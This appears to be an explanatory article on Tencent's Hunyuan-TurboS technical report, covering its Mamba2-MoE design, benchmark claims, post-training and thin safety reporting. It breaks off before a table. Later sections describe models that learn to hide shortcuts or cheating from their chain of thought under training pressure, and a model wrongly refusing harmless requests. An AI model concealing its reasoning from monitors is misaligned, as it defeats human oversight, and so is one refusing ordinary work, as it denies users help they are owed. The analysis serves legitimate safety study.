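# Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS Technical Report (May 2025): The Model, Its Training and What It Says About Safety

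## The report and the model it describes

Hunyuan-TurboS is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, whose Hunyuan team published a technical report on it in May 2025. The report covers the model's architecture, training and test scores, and the software that runs it. It discusses safety only in a few scattered sentences in the chapter on training.

Tencent runs TurboS as a commercial service and has not released its weights (also called parameters), the numbers in a model that training sets. Outsiders can send it questions but cannot count its layers or retrain it. So Tencent is the source for nearly everything known about how the model was built and for most of its scores.

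Tencent has built several models related to TurboS. Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent released its weights publicly. Hunyuan-Turbo is the earlier commercial model that the team uses as the baseline for TurboS's speed. Hunyuan-T1 specialises in long reasoning, and the team used its worked solutions to help teach TurboS when to think at length.

### Attention, Mamba and experts

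A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. To make each prediction, it passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Some layers mix information between tokens, while others, called feed-forward layers, process each token separately.

Transformer attention is the usual way to do the mixing. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the match scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. The layer can therefore use information from any earlier token directly, however far back it is. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to about 34 billion for 256K (262,144) tokens.

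Attention also takes up memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the number of tokens and attention layers. To keep it smaller, TurboS uses grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one set of keys and values.

Mamba2, which the researchers Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2024, does the mixing differently. The layer carries a running state h of fixed size through the text. At each token t it fades the old state a little, adds something from the new input x, and reads its output y from the result:

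hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The factors a, B and C depend on the token, so the layer can retain some information and let the rest fade. Each token takes the same amount of computation, and the state uses as much memory after 200,000 tokens as after ten. But a fixed-size state cannot keep everything. A name that appeared once, 100,000 tokens ago, may have faded by the time the model is asked about it, so designers of hybrid models keep some attention layers.

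Mixture of experts (MoE) reduces computation in the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many parameters while using only a fraction of them to process each token.

In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

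### The design of TurboS

TurboS has 560 billion parameters, of which 56 billion are active for any one token. The team pre-trained it on 16 trillion tokens and lengthened its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, from 4K tokens to 32K and then to 256K. Training on long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers usually do it late.

Of the model's 128 layers, 57 are Mamba2, 7 are attention and 64 are feed-forward with an MoE structure. Each feed-forward network counts as a separate layer here, whereas most descriptions of Transformers count attention and the feed-forward network after it as one layer. Counted that way, TurboS would have 64 layers.

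With the same attention settings, 7 attention layers need about a ninth of the cache that 64 would need. Tencent lists settings for its later model Hy3 of 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long. With those settings, one token adds 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per attention layer, or 4,096 bytes at two bytes a number, so a text of 262,144 tokens takes one gibibyte per layer. Seven layers would need 7 gibibytes for that text and 64 layers would need 64, and a busy server holds many texts at once. The Mamba2 layers also need memory for their states, but that amount does not grow with the length of the text.

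The team's description of the model's blocks does not match its layer counts. The team writes that the model consists of two kinds of block: AMF (attention, then Mamba2, then feed-forward) and MF (Mamba2, then feed-forward). Each kind contains one Mamba2 layer and one feed-forward layer, so the model should have equal numbers of the two. But the team reports 57 Mamba2 layers and 64 feed-forward layers, and does not explain the difference. There are also seven attention layers, so perhaps each has its own feed-forward layer that the block names leave out. This is a guess, and nobody outside Tencent can check it because the weights are closed.

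The team compared the pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning, with three open-weight models at the same stage: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. TurboS did best on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, scoring 54.63 against 44.06 for second-placed Qwen3. Its lead over Qwen3 on MMLU, an older and broader knowledge test, was negligible (87.94 against 87.81). It came last of the four on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, with 77.64. The comparison is a little uneven because TurboS uses 56 billion parameters per token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, Qwen3 22 billion and Llama 17 billion. Mamba2 reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it doesn't reduce the number of parameters used per token.

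### Speed and repetition

Tencent reports that TurboS runs 1.8 times as fast as Hunyuan-Turbo, an MoE model built purely from Transformer layers. It gives this figure after describing several engineering improvements, including new low-level code for the Mamba2 layers and a better spread of the experts across processors, so the gain can't all be credited to Mamba2. Tencent does not break down the gain or give the text length or hardware used in the comparison. Because Mamba2's advantage depends on text length, a prospective user can learn little from a single figure.

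The hybrid design also caused a problem in long outputs, where the model tended to repeat itself when the team stored the Mamba2 states in the usual 16-bit formats. The team attributes this to Mamba's lack of a global view of the text. Rounding presumably contributes too, since each state builds on the one before and small errors can carry forward. The team reports that storing the states as 32-bit numbers (fp32) brought long outputs up to the quality of full-attention models and cut the tokens used on hard mathematics and competition programming by 35% to 45%. The size of that reduction suggests that much of the 16-bit version's output was wasted.

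### The headline results of May 2025

The best-known figure in the report, and the main result that Tencent did not produce itself, comes from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. On 18 May 2025, the 16 April snapshot of TurboS scored 1356 (95% interval ±7) from 4,863 votes. The team describes this as a top-7 place among 239 models. TurboS was ninth by score but shared seventh place with DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1369) and GPT-4.1 (1365), because the Arena lets models share a rank when their intervals are close.

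The team also writes that TurboS outperformed Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash (1352) and OpenAI's o4-mini (1345). The interval for TurboS (1349 to 1363) overlaps with those for Gemini-2.0-Flash (1348 to 1357) and o4-mini (1336 to 1352). A four-point lead over Gemini-2.0-Flash means winning about 50.6% of head-to-head votes, which is a tie. The lead over o4-mini means winning about 51.6%, and because those two intervals barely overlap, there may well have been a real but tiny difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first with 1446, would have won about 63% of votes against TurboS.

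The full leaderboard in the appendix includes an earlier snapshot of TurboS, dated 26 February, which scored 1299, barely above the 1293 of the January version of Hunyuan-Turbo. Voters therefore saw little or no gain from the new architecture at first. TurboS then gained its 57 points between February and April. The team does not list what it changed in those weeks. Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seem the most likely cause, since a developer would probably not redo pre-training in under two months.

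The second headline figure is an average of 77.9% over 23 automated benchmarks, five of them under the label "alignment", which there means how well people like the answers. Here TurboS came second of seven:

| Model | Average over 23 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 80.2 |
| TurboS (16 April 2025) | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 71.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k | 70.7 |
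| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4 |

These averages do not quite follow from the scores printed above them. With the two tests marked out of ten rescaled to 100, the plain mean is 78.7 for TurboS and 80.9 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. The discrepancy matters little, because the order stays the same and the gap is roughly unchanged.

The team presents the mathematics results as a comparison among "no-reasoning models", which answer without a long written chain of thought. TurboS, however, does write one when it treats a problem as hard. It scored 40.0 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 30.0 for GPT-4.5 and 10.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lead over those two is therefore partly due to being allowed to work longer. DeepSeek-V3-0324 still beat it, with 50.0. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, TurboS had the lowest score of the seven models (89.0), but all of them scored 89 or more, so the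 test did little to distinguish them.

In 2025, TurboS's results were close behind those of the leading models. Tencent has since replaced it.

### What came after

Hunyuan 2.0, which Tencent also calls Hy2, followed in December 2025. Early in 2026 the company rebuilt its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and in April Tencent (2026) released a preview of the next generation, Hy3. Tencent (2026) released the finished Hy3 on 6 July, publishing its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Anyone can therefore inspect how Hy3 works in ways that were never possible with TurboS.

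Hy3 has no Mamba layers. Tencent's model card does not say so directly, but it lists 80 layers with 64 attention heads and has no entry for Mamba. The card for the preview, Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, gives the same figures. Code that other companies wrote to run the model confirms this. In NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.hy_v3.model*, which follows Tencent's configuration file for the preview, all 80 layers are Transformer layers, and each pairs attention with a feed-forward network. The settings in Hugging Face's *Hy3-preview* (2026) also cover attention and experts but not a Mamba state.

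The table counts layers as the TurboS report does, with attention and feed-forward separate.

| | TurboS | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 560 billion | 295 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 56 billion | 21 billion |
| Mamba2 layers | 57 | 0 |
| Attention layers | 7 | 80 |
| Feed-forward layers | 64 | 80 |
| Longest context | 256K tokens | 256K tokens |
| Weights | closed | open |

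By the arithmetic used earlier, a full-length text takes up 80 gibibytes of cache in Hy3, while seven attention layers with the same settings would need 7. Tencent accepted the larger cache and saved elsewhere by making Hy3 about half the size of TurboS, with well under half as many parameters used per token. In its May 2025 report, the Hunyuan team had called TurboS the first large Mamba model in industrial use and the start of "a new paradigm". Neither of the 2026 announcements mentions Mamba or gives a reason for leaving it out. Mamba may have given worse results, or a standard Transformer may have been easier to build on the new systems and easier for outside developers to run.

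## How the model was trained to reason and answer

A pre-trained model can continue any text but has no settled way of answering a question, so developers teach it one in post-training. The Hunyuan team's report, *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), describes four parts of TurboS's post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT); a method for teaching the model when to reason at length; a cycle of comparisons with other Hunyuan models; and reinforcement learning.

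### Three million examples

The SFT set contains 3 million samples in 13 topics: mathematics, coding, logic, science, language tasks (such as translation), creative writing, multilingual text, complex instructions, role play, factual questions, multi-turn dialogue, the professional fields of finance, law and medicine, and safety. For coding, the team turned snippets from public repositories into pairs of instructions and answers, then filtered them with critic models and by running the code. For finance, law and medicine, it had specialists label the data. The team does not report how many samples each topic has.

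TurboS had already seen many questions with answers before SFT began. Near the end of pre-training, the team ran an "annealing" stage of 300 billion tokens, in which it quickly lowered the size of the training updates. It moved a substantial part of its instruction data into that stage, including long worked solutions.

The team classed mathematics, coding, science and logic as reasoning data and prepared answers of varying length for them. For other topics it mostly kept short answers. Every sample is a problem followed by a response, which includes any reasoning. The team says DeepSeek and Qwen used system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) to control how their models reason. TurboS instead has to infer from the problem how much reasoning to write.

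### Building a teacher that varies its length

The worked solutions come from a separate teacher model, trained with the method the team calls adaptive long-short CoT fusion. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before or within its answer. The team built the teacher's training data as follows:

1. It trained a pre-trained model, Hunyuan-Base, to answer reasoning problems with a short CoT.
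2. It ran this short-CoT model on all the reasoning problems and checked the answers. Correct responses went straight into the training set.
3. Where the answer was wrong, it gave the problem and the failed response to Hunyuan-T1, Tencent's long-reasoning model, which continued from there to a new answer. The team then converted T1's reasoning and answer into the short style.
4. It repeated the T1 step until the answer was right, then joined all the failed attempts and the correct answer into a single training response.

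Training Hunyuan-Base on the result produced the first version of the teacher.

In this data, the length of a response depends on how hard the problem was for one particular model. The response is short if that model solved the problem on the first try, but long if it took four tries, because the three failed attempts are included. A model trained on such examples should learn to stop when its answer is good and to continue when it isn't. But when the team built the data, a checker with the correct answer determined whether to continue. TurboS has no such checker in use, so it has to detect its own mistakes. That seems to me the hardest part of the method, and the team gives no figure for how often TurboS stops too early or continues needlessly.

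The procedure also needs problems with known answers, which probably explains why the team applied it only to reasoning data. If the team trained the teacher on every word of the joined responses, the teacher was trained to write the failed attempts as well as the corrections. Developers can exclude such passages from the training signal, but the team doesn't mention doing so.

### Rewarding short correct answers

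The team then improved the teacher with reinforcement learning, using two rewards. The difficulty-adaptive reward favoured long reasoning on hard problems and short reasoning on easy ones. The team estimated each prompt's difficulty by sampling responses of varying depth. The compression reward gave shorter responses higher scores when several were equally correct.

The learning method was GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 as Group Relative Policy Optimization. (The Hunyuan team cites their paper but wrongly expands the letters as "Generative Reward Preference Optimization".) The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. In standard GRPO, the answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

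Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Here is an invented example with four answers, a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.41:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.23 |
| Long, correct | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.74 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.4 | −0.98 |
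| Wrong | 0 | −0.4 | −0.98 |

The short correct answer gains most, but the long correct one still gains. Being right matters much more than being brief.

That changes when all four answers are correct. Suppose two short ones earn 0.9 and two long ones earn 0.7. The mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the long answers less likely, even though they are correct. If the penalty were a tenth as large (0.9 against 0.88), the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the change. Under the standard formula, then, the pressure to be brief is strongest on problems the model already solves every time, which may be where a developer wants it.

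The team gives no formula for its penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formula for a similar penalty from the developers of the Kimi models. The shortest answer in the group gains 0.5, the longest loses 0.5, and the others fall in between in proportion to their length. A weight then scales these amounts. Wrong answers can lose points for length but never gain any for brevity, which avoids rewarding the model for giving up quickly.

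### Deliberation learning

With the teacher's solutions in the SFT set, the team trained a first version of TurboS and then looked for its weaknesses. It calls this stage deliberation learning. Each round has three steps:

- **Judging.** TurboS and other Hunyuan models (the team names Hunyuan-Large, Hunyuan-Turbo and Hunyuan-T1) answer the same prompts. A panel of judge models compares the answers in pairs and scores them for accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, conciseness and adherence to instructions.
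- **Finding weaknesses.** Human experts study the comparisons, including failures the automatic scores missed, and draw up a profile of what TurboS does badly.
- **Fine-tuning.** Experts write good answers to prompts of the kinds TurboS lost on, and the team trains on them, moving from easier tasks to harder ones. Then the next round begins.

The experts are important here because the team built the judge models from TurboS itself, so the judges may well overlook the errors that TurboS makes. The opponents are all Hunyuan models too. If they all get something wrong, TurboS won't lose to them on it, and the experts will have little reason to look there. The team regularly calibrated the judges against human evaluations, which should help with the errors the judges overlook but not with those the opponents share. The team doesn't report how many rounds it ran or how much TurboS improved in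 each.

### The reward system

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, so the team built a system with more than 30 scoring services across 16 sub-topics. For programming, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) runs unit tests in 36 languages. For mathematics and similar tasks, a small classifier checks whether the final answer matches the known one, ignoring differences in format or units, and returns 1 or 0.

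For most other tasks, a generative reward model compares two answers to the same prompt and predicts which is better. It also receives a reference answer, which serves as a loose guide when the task is open-ended. The team trained it on about 200,000 human-labelled pairs, and swapped the order of the answers in some of the training data so that the model would not favour whichever came first.

The annotators agreed more than 93% of the time, which is high for judgements that include creative writing and open conversation. The team describes the 200,000 labels as "high-confidence", so it may have dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed. If so, the reward model learned from the clearer cases and could be less reliable on close ones.

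### Two rounds of reinforcement learning

The first GRPO stage used 300,000 samples, with a 2:2:1 ratio of code, mathematics, and logic and science combined. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to score automatically, and multiple-choice and true-or-false questions because a model can guess the right answer.

The second stage used 160,000 general instructions in 12 tracks, from translation and role play to safety, and kept 10% reasoning data in the mix. In both stages the team penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty was small at first, to encourage exploration, and larger in the second stage, so that general training would not erase earlier skills.

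The team also changed the standard method. It removed prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed, because when every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. It also changed how it calculates advantages, because the standard formula compares answers only with each other. If four poor answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 (again invented), the best of them has a positive advantage, so training would encourage it even though it is bad. The team's "group reward adjustment" rescales the rewards so that bad answers get negative advantages and good ones get positive advantages. The team gives no formula for this either.

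Neither stage, as described, includes the teacher's length penalty. The pressure towards short reasoning seems to have reached TurboS mainly through the teacher's examples.

### What the token test shows

To measure the savings, the team sent 6,000 prompts to TurboS and two reasoning models, ran each prompt five times and averaged the output length. STEM problems made up 30% of the prompts, and general requests made up the other 70%. The last column below is my rough estimate of the computation per answer. For DeepSeek-R1, I used 37 billion active parameters, the same as for DeepSeek-V3, the model it is built on.

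| Model | Average output tokens | Active parameters | Tokens × active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboS | 1,207.8 | 56 billion | 68 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,283.5 | 37 billion | 84 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2,979.2 | 22 billion | 66 trillion |

TurboS generated about 53% as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1 and 41% as many as Qwen3. Gaps that large across 90,000 outputs are unlikely to be due to chance. At equal prices per token, a customer would pay about half as much or less.

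The team also says that TurboS needs only 40.5% of Qwen3's "generation cost". That doesn't follow, because each TurboS token passes through two and a half times as many parameters as a Qwen3 token. By the estimate in the table, TurboS uses about a fifth less computation per answer than DeepSeek-R1 and slightly more than Qwen3. The estimate excludes attention, which takes less computation in TurboS, so TurboS probably compares somewhat better with Qwen3 than the table shows, but the reduction would still be far from 60%.

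A more important omission is that the team doesn't report how many of the 6,000 prompts each model answered well. It cites Chatbot Arena, where TurboS scored one point higher than DeepSeek-R1, but Arena votes measure preference rather than accuracy, and on different questions. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the fine-tuned Qwen3 appears in the team's comparison on 23 benchmarks. So TurboS may have matched their accuracy with half the words, or it may have been less accurate on the hard problems.

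The team also presents the result as proof that its adaptive method works. Showing that would require an ablation, meaning a comparison with a version of TurboS trained without the method, because other things could have shortened the output. The judges in deliberation learning scored conciseness, and the switch to 32-bit Mamba2 states also cut tokens on hard problems. Training on shorter examples also doesn't always make a model brief. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned from compressed versions of long reasoning and still wrote at length. A breakdown of the result by difficulty would help too, because with 70% general prompts, a model that never reasoned at length outside STEM would also have a low average.

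Shortening a model's reasoning can also make it less safe. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after they were trained or prompted to reason more briefly. On Qwen3-8B, a method called L1, which trains a model to keep to a length target, cut the share of harmful prompts answered safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, while accuracy on a multilingual test rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Other methods did less damage, and some raised the safety score on other models. A developer who measures only accuracy and token counts would miss any loss of safety.

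### Is the shorter reasoning still a good record?

People can read a model's chain of thought (CoT) to see how it reached an answer and to catch it doing something it shouldn't, but only if the text reflects what actually drove the answer. The team calls its rewriting of long reasoning "lossless compression", which probably means that the answer stays right and the main steps survive, though strictly it would mean that the original could be recovered from the short version. The team reports no test of this, or of whether TurboS's reasoning is a faithful account of how it reaches its answers. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), on another way of compressing reasoning, warns that a compressed trace may not be a faithful explanation even when the answer is correct, and advises keeping the original traces where someone may need to audit them.

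The best evidence comes from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure, including the Kimi penalty. To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, first without its CoT and then with it. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. If the CoT raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, the score is 12 out of a possible 40 points, or 30%. To measure monitorability, they added a biasing cue to the prompt, such as a remark that most colleagues favour answer A, and checked whether a monitor reading only the CoT could tell that the cue had changed the answer.

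Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The Kimi penalty had mixed effects. On Qwen3-4B, it shortened the CoT by 75% and lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.0%, while on Qwen3-8B, the CoT shrank by 65% and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Most of the losses came from the models answering less consistently, which no explanation can make up for. Monitorability mostly held up, except under very heavy compression. The models with shortened CoTs usually still admitted that a hint mattered, since this takes only a sentence.

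I find this moderately reassuring about the length penalty. It is less relevant to the rewriting, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened each model's own reasoning, whereas TurboS learned from another model's reasoning after its style had been changed. TurboS still generates its own text in use, and each word can influence the next. But it has learned to write something that looks like a tidy solution, which may leave out the hunches and side considerations that would be most useful to a monitor.

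Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training pressure on a model's reasoning clearly did harm. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

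A length penalty among correct answers depends on length alone, whereas Google's penalty targeted a subject, so a model could score better by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. Under a length penalty, dropping an admission helps no more than dropping any other sentence of the same length, and a model gains far more by cutting a page of repeated checks. There is still some risk that the model will drop admissions, since they are rarely needed to reach the right answer.

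The reward system may be a greater concern than the length penalty. TurboS writes its reasoning inside its response, so a reward model that scores the whole response also scores the reasoning. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that mention something undesirable, TurboS could learn to leave that out of its reasoning as well, much as in Google's run. The team doesn't say whether its scoring services removed the reasoning first. Even removing it might not be enough. In small experiments described in the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output led them to omit it from their reasoning too. Checking whether this happened to TurboS would require comparing its reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, and only Tencent has the earlier versions.

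## What the report says about safety and harmlessness

The Hunyuan team gives safety four sentences in its report, plus one word in a list. None of it is a result.

### The three passages

Safety is the last of the 13 topics in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The *Hunyuan-TurboS* team writes that it used "nearly 1,000 safety categories" to measure the diversity and coverage of this data. A classification model continuously picks out risky data, and a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) looks for flaws. The report doesn't list the categories or give the number of examples in them. It also doesn't explain what happens to the risky data, which Tencent might delete or pair with safe answers and train on.

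The one word is "harmlessness", one of the six dimensions that the judge models score in deliberation learning. The team doesn't define it.

The last passage is about the second stage of GRPO, where safety is one of 12 tracks. The team used classifiers and "refusal heuristics" to find "safe response pairs", which it added to its preference datasets. Reward models learn from the labelled answer pairs in these datasets, and presumably the safe answer in each pair was marked as better.

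A few other passages relate to safety indirectly. The team isolates its code sandbox from files and networks, but this protects Tencent's own machines from programs the model writes during training. It also rewards TurboS for not making up facts. A false medical answer can hurt someone, but the team treats factual accuracy as a matter of knowledge rather than safety. The team filters the pre-training text for quality and duplicates but doesn't mention removing dangerous material.

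The report says that harmlessness was one of several criteria used in training TurboS, but it does not claim that the model reached any particular level of harmlessness.

### What the team leaves out

The team tested the finished model on 23 benchmarks, none of them a safety benchmark. It gives no refusal rate and no findings from the red team. It reports no test for frontier risk, meaning severe harm from very capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Nor does it name a safety result that would have stopped the release. (Tencent has since begun to make statements of this kind. It described the biological capabilities of its Hy4 model as well below high-risk thresholds, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026).)

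In Tencent's defence, I think a short technical report about architecture and training need not list all internal testing, so the team's silence doesn't show that Tencent released TurboS untested. The team's mention of a red team supports this, since a red team that does its job produces findings. Some safeguards also sit outside the model, and a report on training has little reason to cover them. In September 2026 a Tencent vice-president, Zhu Dianjun, described a firewall that checks the inputs and outputs of the company's models, along with separate systems that filter risky content, as 赵 reported in *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重* (2026).

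But the reply only defends Tencent against the charge of not testing, and readers still don't know how the tests went. Lack of space is also a weak excuse, because the report names all 36 programming languages that the team's sandbox supports and could have given an unsafe-response rate in one line. That rate is the share of risky test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer.

### Harmlessness, refusal, coverage and alignment

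Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The chatbot could name the common combinations, warn against them and explain what to do after an accident, or it could say "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Both answers are harmless in the ordinary sense, but the second is a refusal and could leave the person in more danger than before.

Harmlessness therefore depends on what an answer could lead to, and refusal is just one way of answering. The two often go together because declining is the easiest way to avoid giving dangerous help, but a model that refuses more often is not necessarily more harmless. *Who Judges the Judges?*, a Chinese safety benchmark from September 2026, compared four models and found unsafe-response rates from 11.06% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5. Differences in refusal rates alone did not explain this order.

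Safety coverage is the range of risks that a dataset includes. The team's figure of nearly 1,000 categories describes coverage, and it is the only number in the safety passages. Wide coverage is useful because a model may handle a kind of request badly if its training data had no examples of it, but readers can infer little from coverage about how the model behaves. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested eleven models on the same set of risk categories. On child safety, their unsafe-response rates ranged from 1.2% to 22.6% on ordinary prompts and from 9.8% to 73.1% on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. One model's rate rose from 1.8% to 64.4%. These results involve the coverage of a test, whereas Tencent's figure describes training data, but a model could also handle a risk badly even though its training data included it.

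Alignment is the broadest of these words. In AI safety research it usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. The Hunyuan team uses it more loosely, applying "safety alignment" to the preference pairs and describing a group of benchmarks in terms of alignment with human preferences. It also claims "state-of-the-art alignment performance" for TurboS on IFEval, an instruction-following test on which the model came fourth of seven.

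### How a dangerous answer could win

The team combines the judges' scores on the six dimensions by "a consensus mechanism, such as majority voting or a weighted scoring system", but gives no weights. How much harmlessness counts depends on those weights. For example, if a user asked for something dangerous and one model provided it in a polished answer while another refused, the weights could determine which model scored higher.

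| Dimension | Dangerous answer | Safe refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 |
| Helpfulness | 9 | 3 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 10 |
| Coherence | 9 | 9 |
| Conciseness | 9 | 9 |
| Adherence to instructions | 9 | 3 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 6.8 |

With equal weights, the dangerous answer beats the refusal by one point. It would also win if each dimension counted as one vote, by three to one with two ties. The refusal's eight-point lead on harmlessness doesn't make up for its losses on helpfulness and adherence.

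Tencent could fix this simply by giving harmlessness either a veto or more weight. With a veto, an answer whose harmlessness score is below some threshold would lose, whatever its other scores. If harmlessness instead counts k times as much as each other dimension, the totals are 45 + 2k for the dangerous answer and 31 + 10k for the refusal, so the refusal wins once k exceeds 1.75. That is a modest change, but a fixed weight that works here could fail where the refusal scores even lower on the other dimensions, a problem a veto doesn't have. The team doesn't say whether it used either method.

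The judges might also have treated the dimensions differently. If Tencent told them that a dangerous answer is never helpful, the first answer would lose most of its lead. Another safe answer, besides the refusal, could decline the dangerous part but help with a legitimate need behind the request. It might score 9, 7, 10, 9, 8 and 6, for a mean of 8.2, which would beat the dangerous answer even with equal weights.

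Deliberation learning uses the scores mainly to find TurboS's weaknesses, so a verdict that wrongly favors a dangerous answer over a refusal does harm indirectly, by distorting which weaknesses are found. If TurboS gives the dangerous answer and Hunyuan-T1 refuses, TurboS wins and the case doesn't show up as a weakness. If the roles are reversed, TurboS's refusal looks like the weakness. The human experts who review the comparisons would probably notice the second mistake, but the first is easier to miss because nothing marks the case for attention.

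### What a refusal heuristic can get wrong

A heuristic is a rule of thumb. The team doesn't give its rules for spotting refusals, but the usual method is to search for stock phrases. *N-GLARE* (2025), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I'm sorry". Such a rule is cheap and works well on plain refusals, but it can fail in several ways:

- A model apologises and then gives the dangerous information anyway. The rule sees the apology and counts the answer as safe.
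- A programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". The rule again counts the answer as safe. If that refusal goes into the preference data as the better answer, training teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.
- A model answers the question about cleaning products with a clear warning. It uses no stock phrase, so a rule that equates safety with refusal marks a careful answer as unsafe.

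The last of these may be common. In *SafeRBench* (2025), Gao, Yu and colleagues put harmful queries to 19 reasoning models, including Hunyuan-T1, and used phrase matching to detect explicit refusals. They found none in 79.88% of T1's answers. A judge model also rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 3. T1's average, rescaled to 100, was 18.85, or about 0.57 on the original scale if the rescaling was simple division. Since every risky answer scores at least 1, the judge must have rated at least 43% of the answers as free of risk. Only about 20% contained an explicit refusal, so at least 23% were free of risk in the judge's view without one. A phrase-matching rule would have missed all of these.

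The Hunyuan team also used classifiers, which may have corrected many such errors. The classifiers could look at the content of an answer while the heuristics handled the obvious cases. The team doesn't report how it combined the two or how often people agreed with the resulting labels, though for its general reward model it does report how often the human annotators agreed.

### The "alignment" scores

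The benchmarks that the team groups under "alignment" might look like the missing safety results. They are preference benchmarks, which test whose answers people, or models standing in for people, like better. The team says as much in its description of them, where it writes of "alignment with human preferences on general topics". It names four:

| Benchmark | How it works | TurboS | Best of the six rivals |
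|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | A judge model marks answers to Chinese questions out of 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 (GPT-4.5) |
| MT-Bench | A judge model marks answers in 80 two-turn conversations out of 10 | 9.3 | 9.2 (GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Arena-Hard | A judge model compares answers to 500 difficult requests with a fixed rival's answers | 91.9 | 94.6 (DeepSeek-V3-0324) |
| AlpacaEval | A judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with a fixed rival's answers | 76.0 | 82.9 (DeepSeek-V3-0324) |

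The team's results table also puts LiveBench under the same heading, although LiveBench checks answers against known correct ones.

These scores show that judge models rate TurboS highly on everyday requests about writing, reasoning, mathematics and code. They have a slight bearing on safety, since a model that insulted users or refused ordinary questions would do badly. But none of MT-Bench's eight question categories is about safety, so a model that would help with any crime could still score 9.3 if it was good at tasks like writing and mathematics. TurboS's Chatbot Arena score has the same limitation, and voters there may well prefer the answer that doesn't refuse.

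### Tests by outsiders

There seems to be no published safety test of the 16 April snapshot of TurboS. Outsiders have tested other Hunyuan models, and the most favourable result comes from March 2025. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's models with five other Chinese models, including one listed as "Hunyuan-turbo-latest". Its ordinary test set has 3,100 cases based on a Chinese safety standard. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

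The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each category, and the means are calculated from these percentages. The DeepSeek figures are for prompts in Chinese, which appear to be the basis of the comparison.

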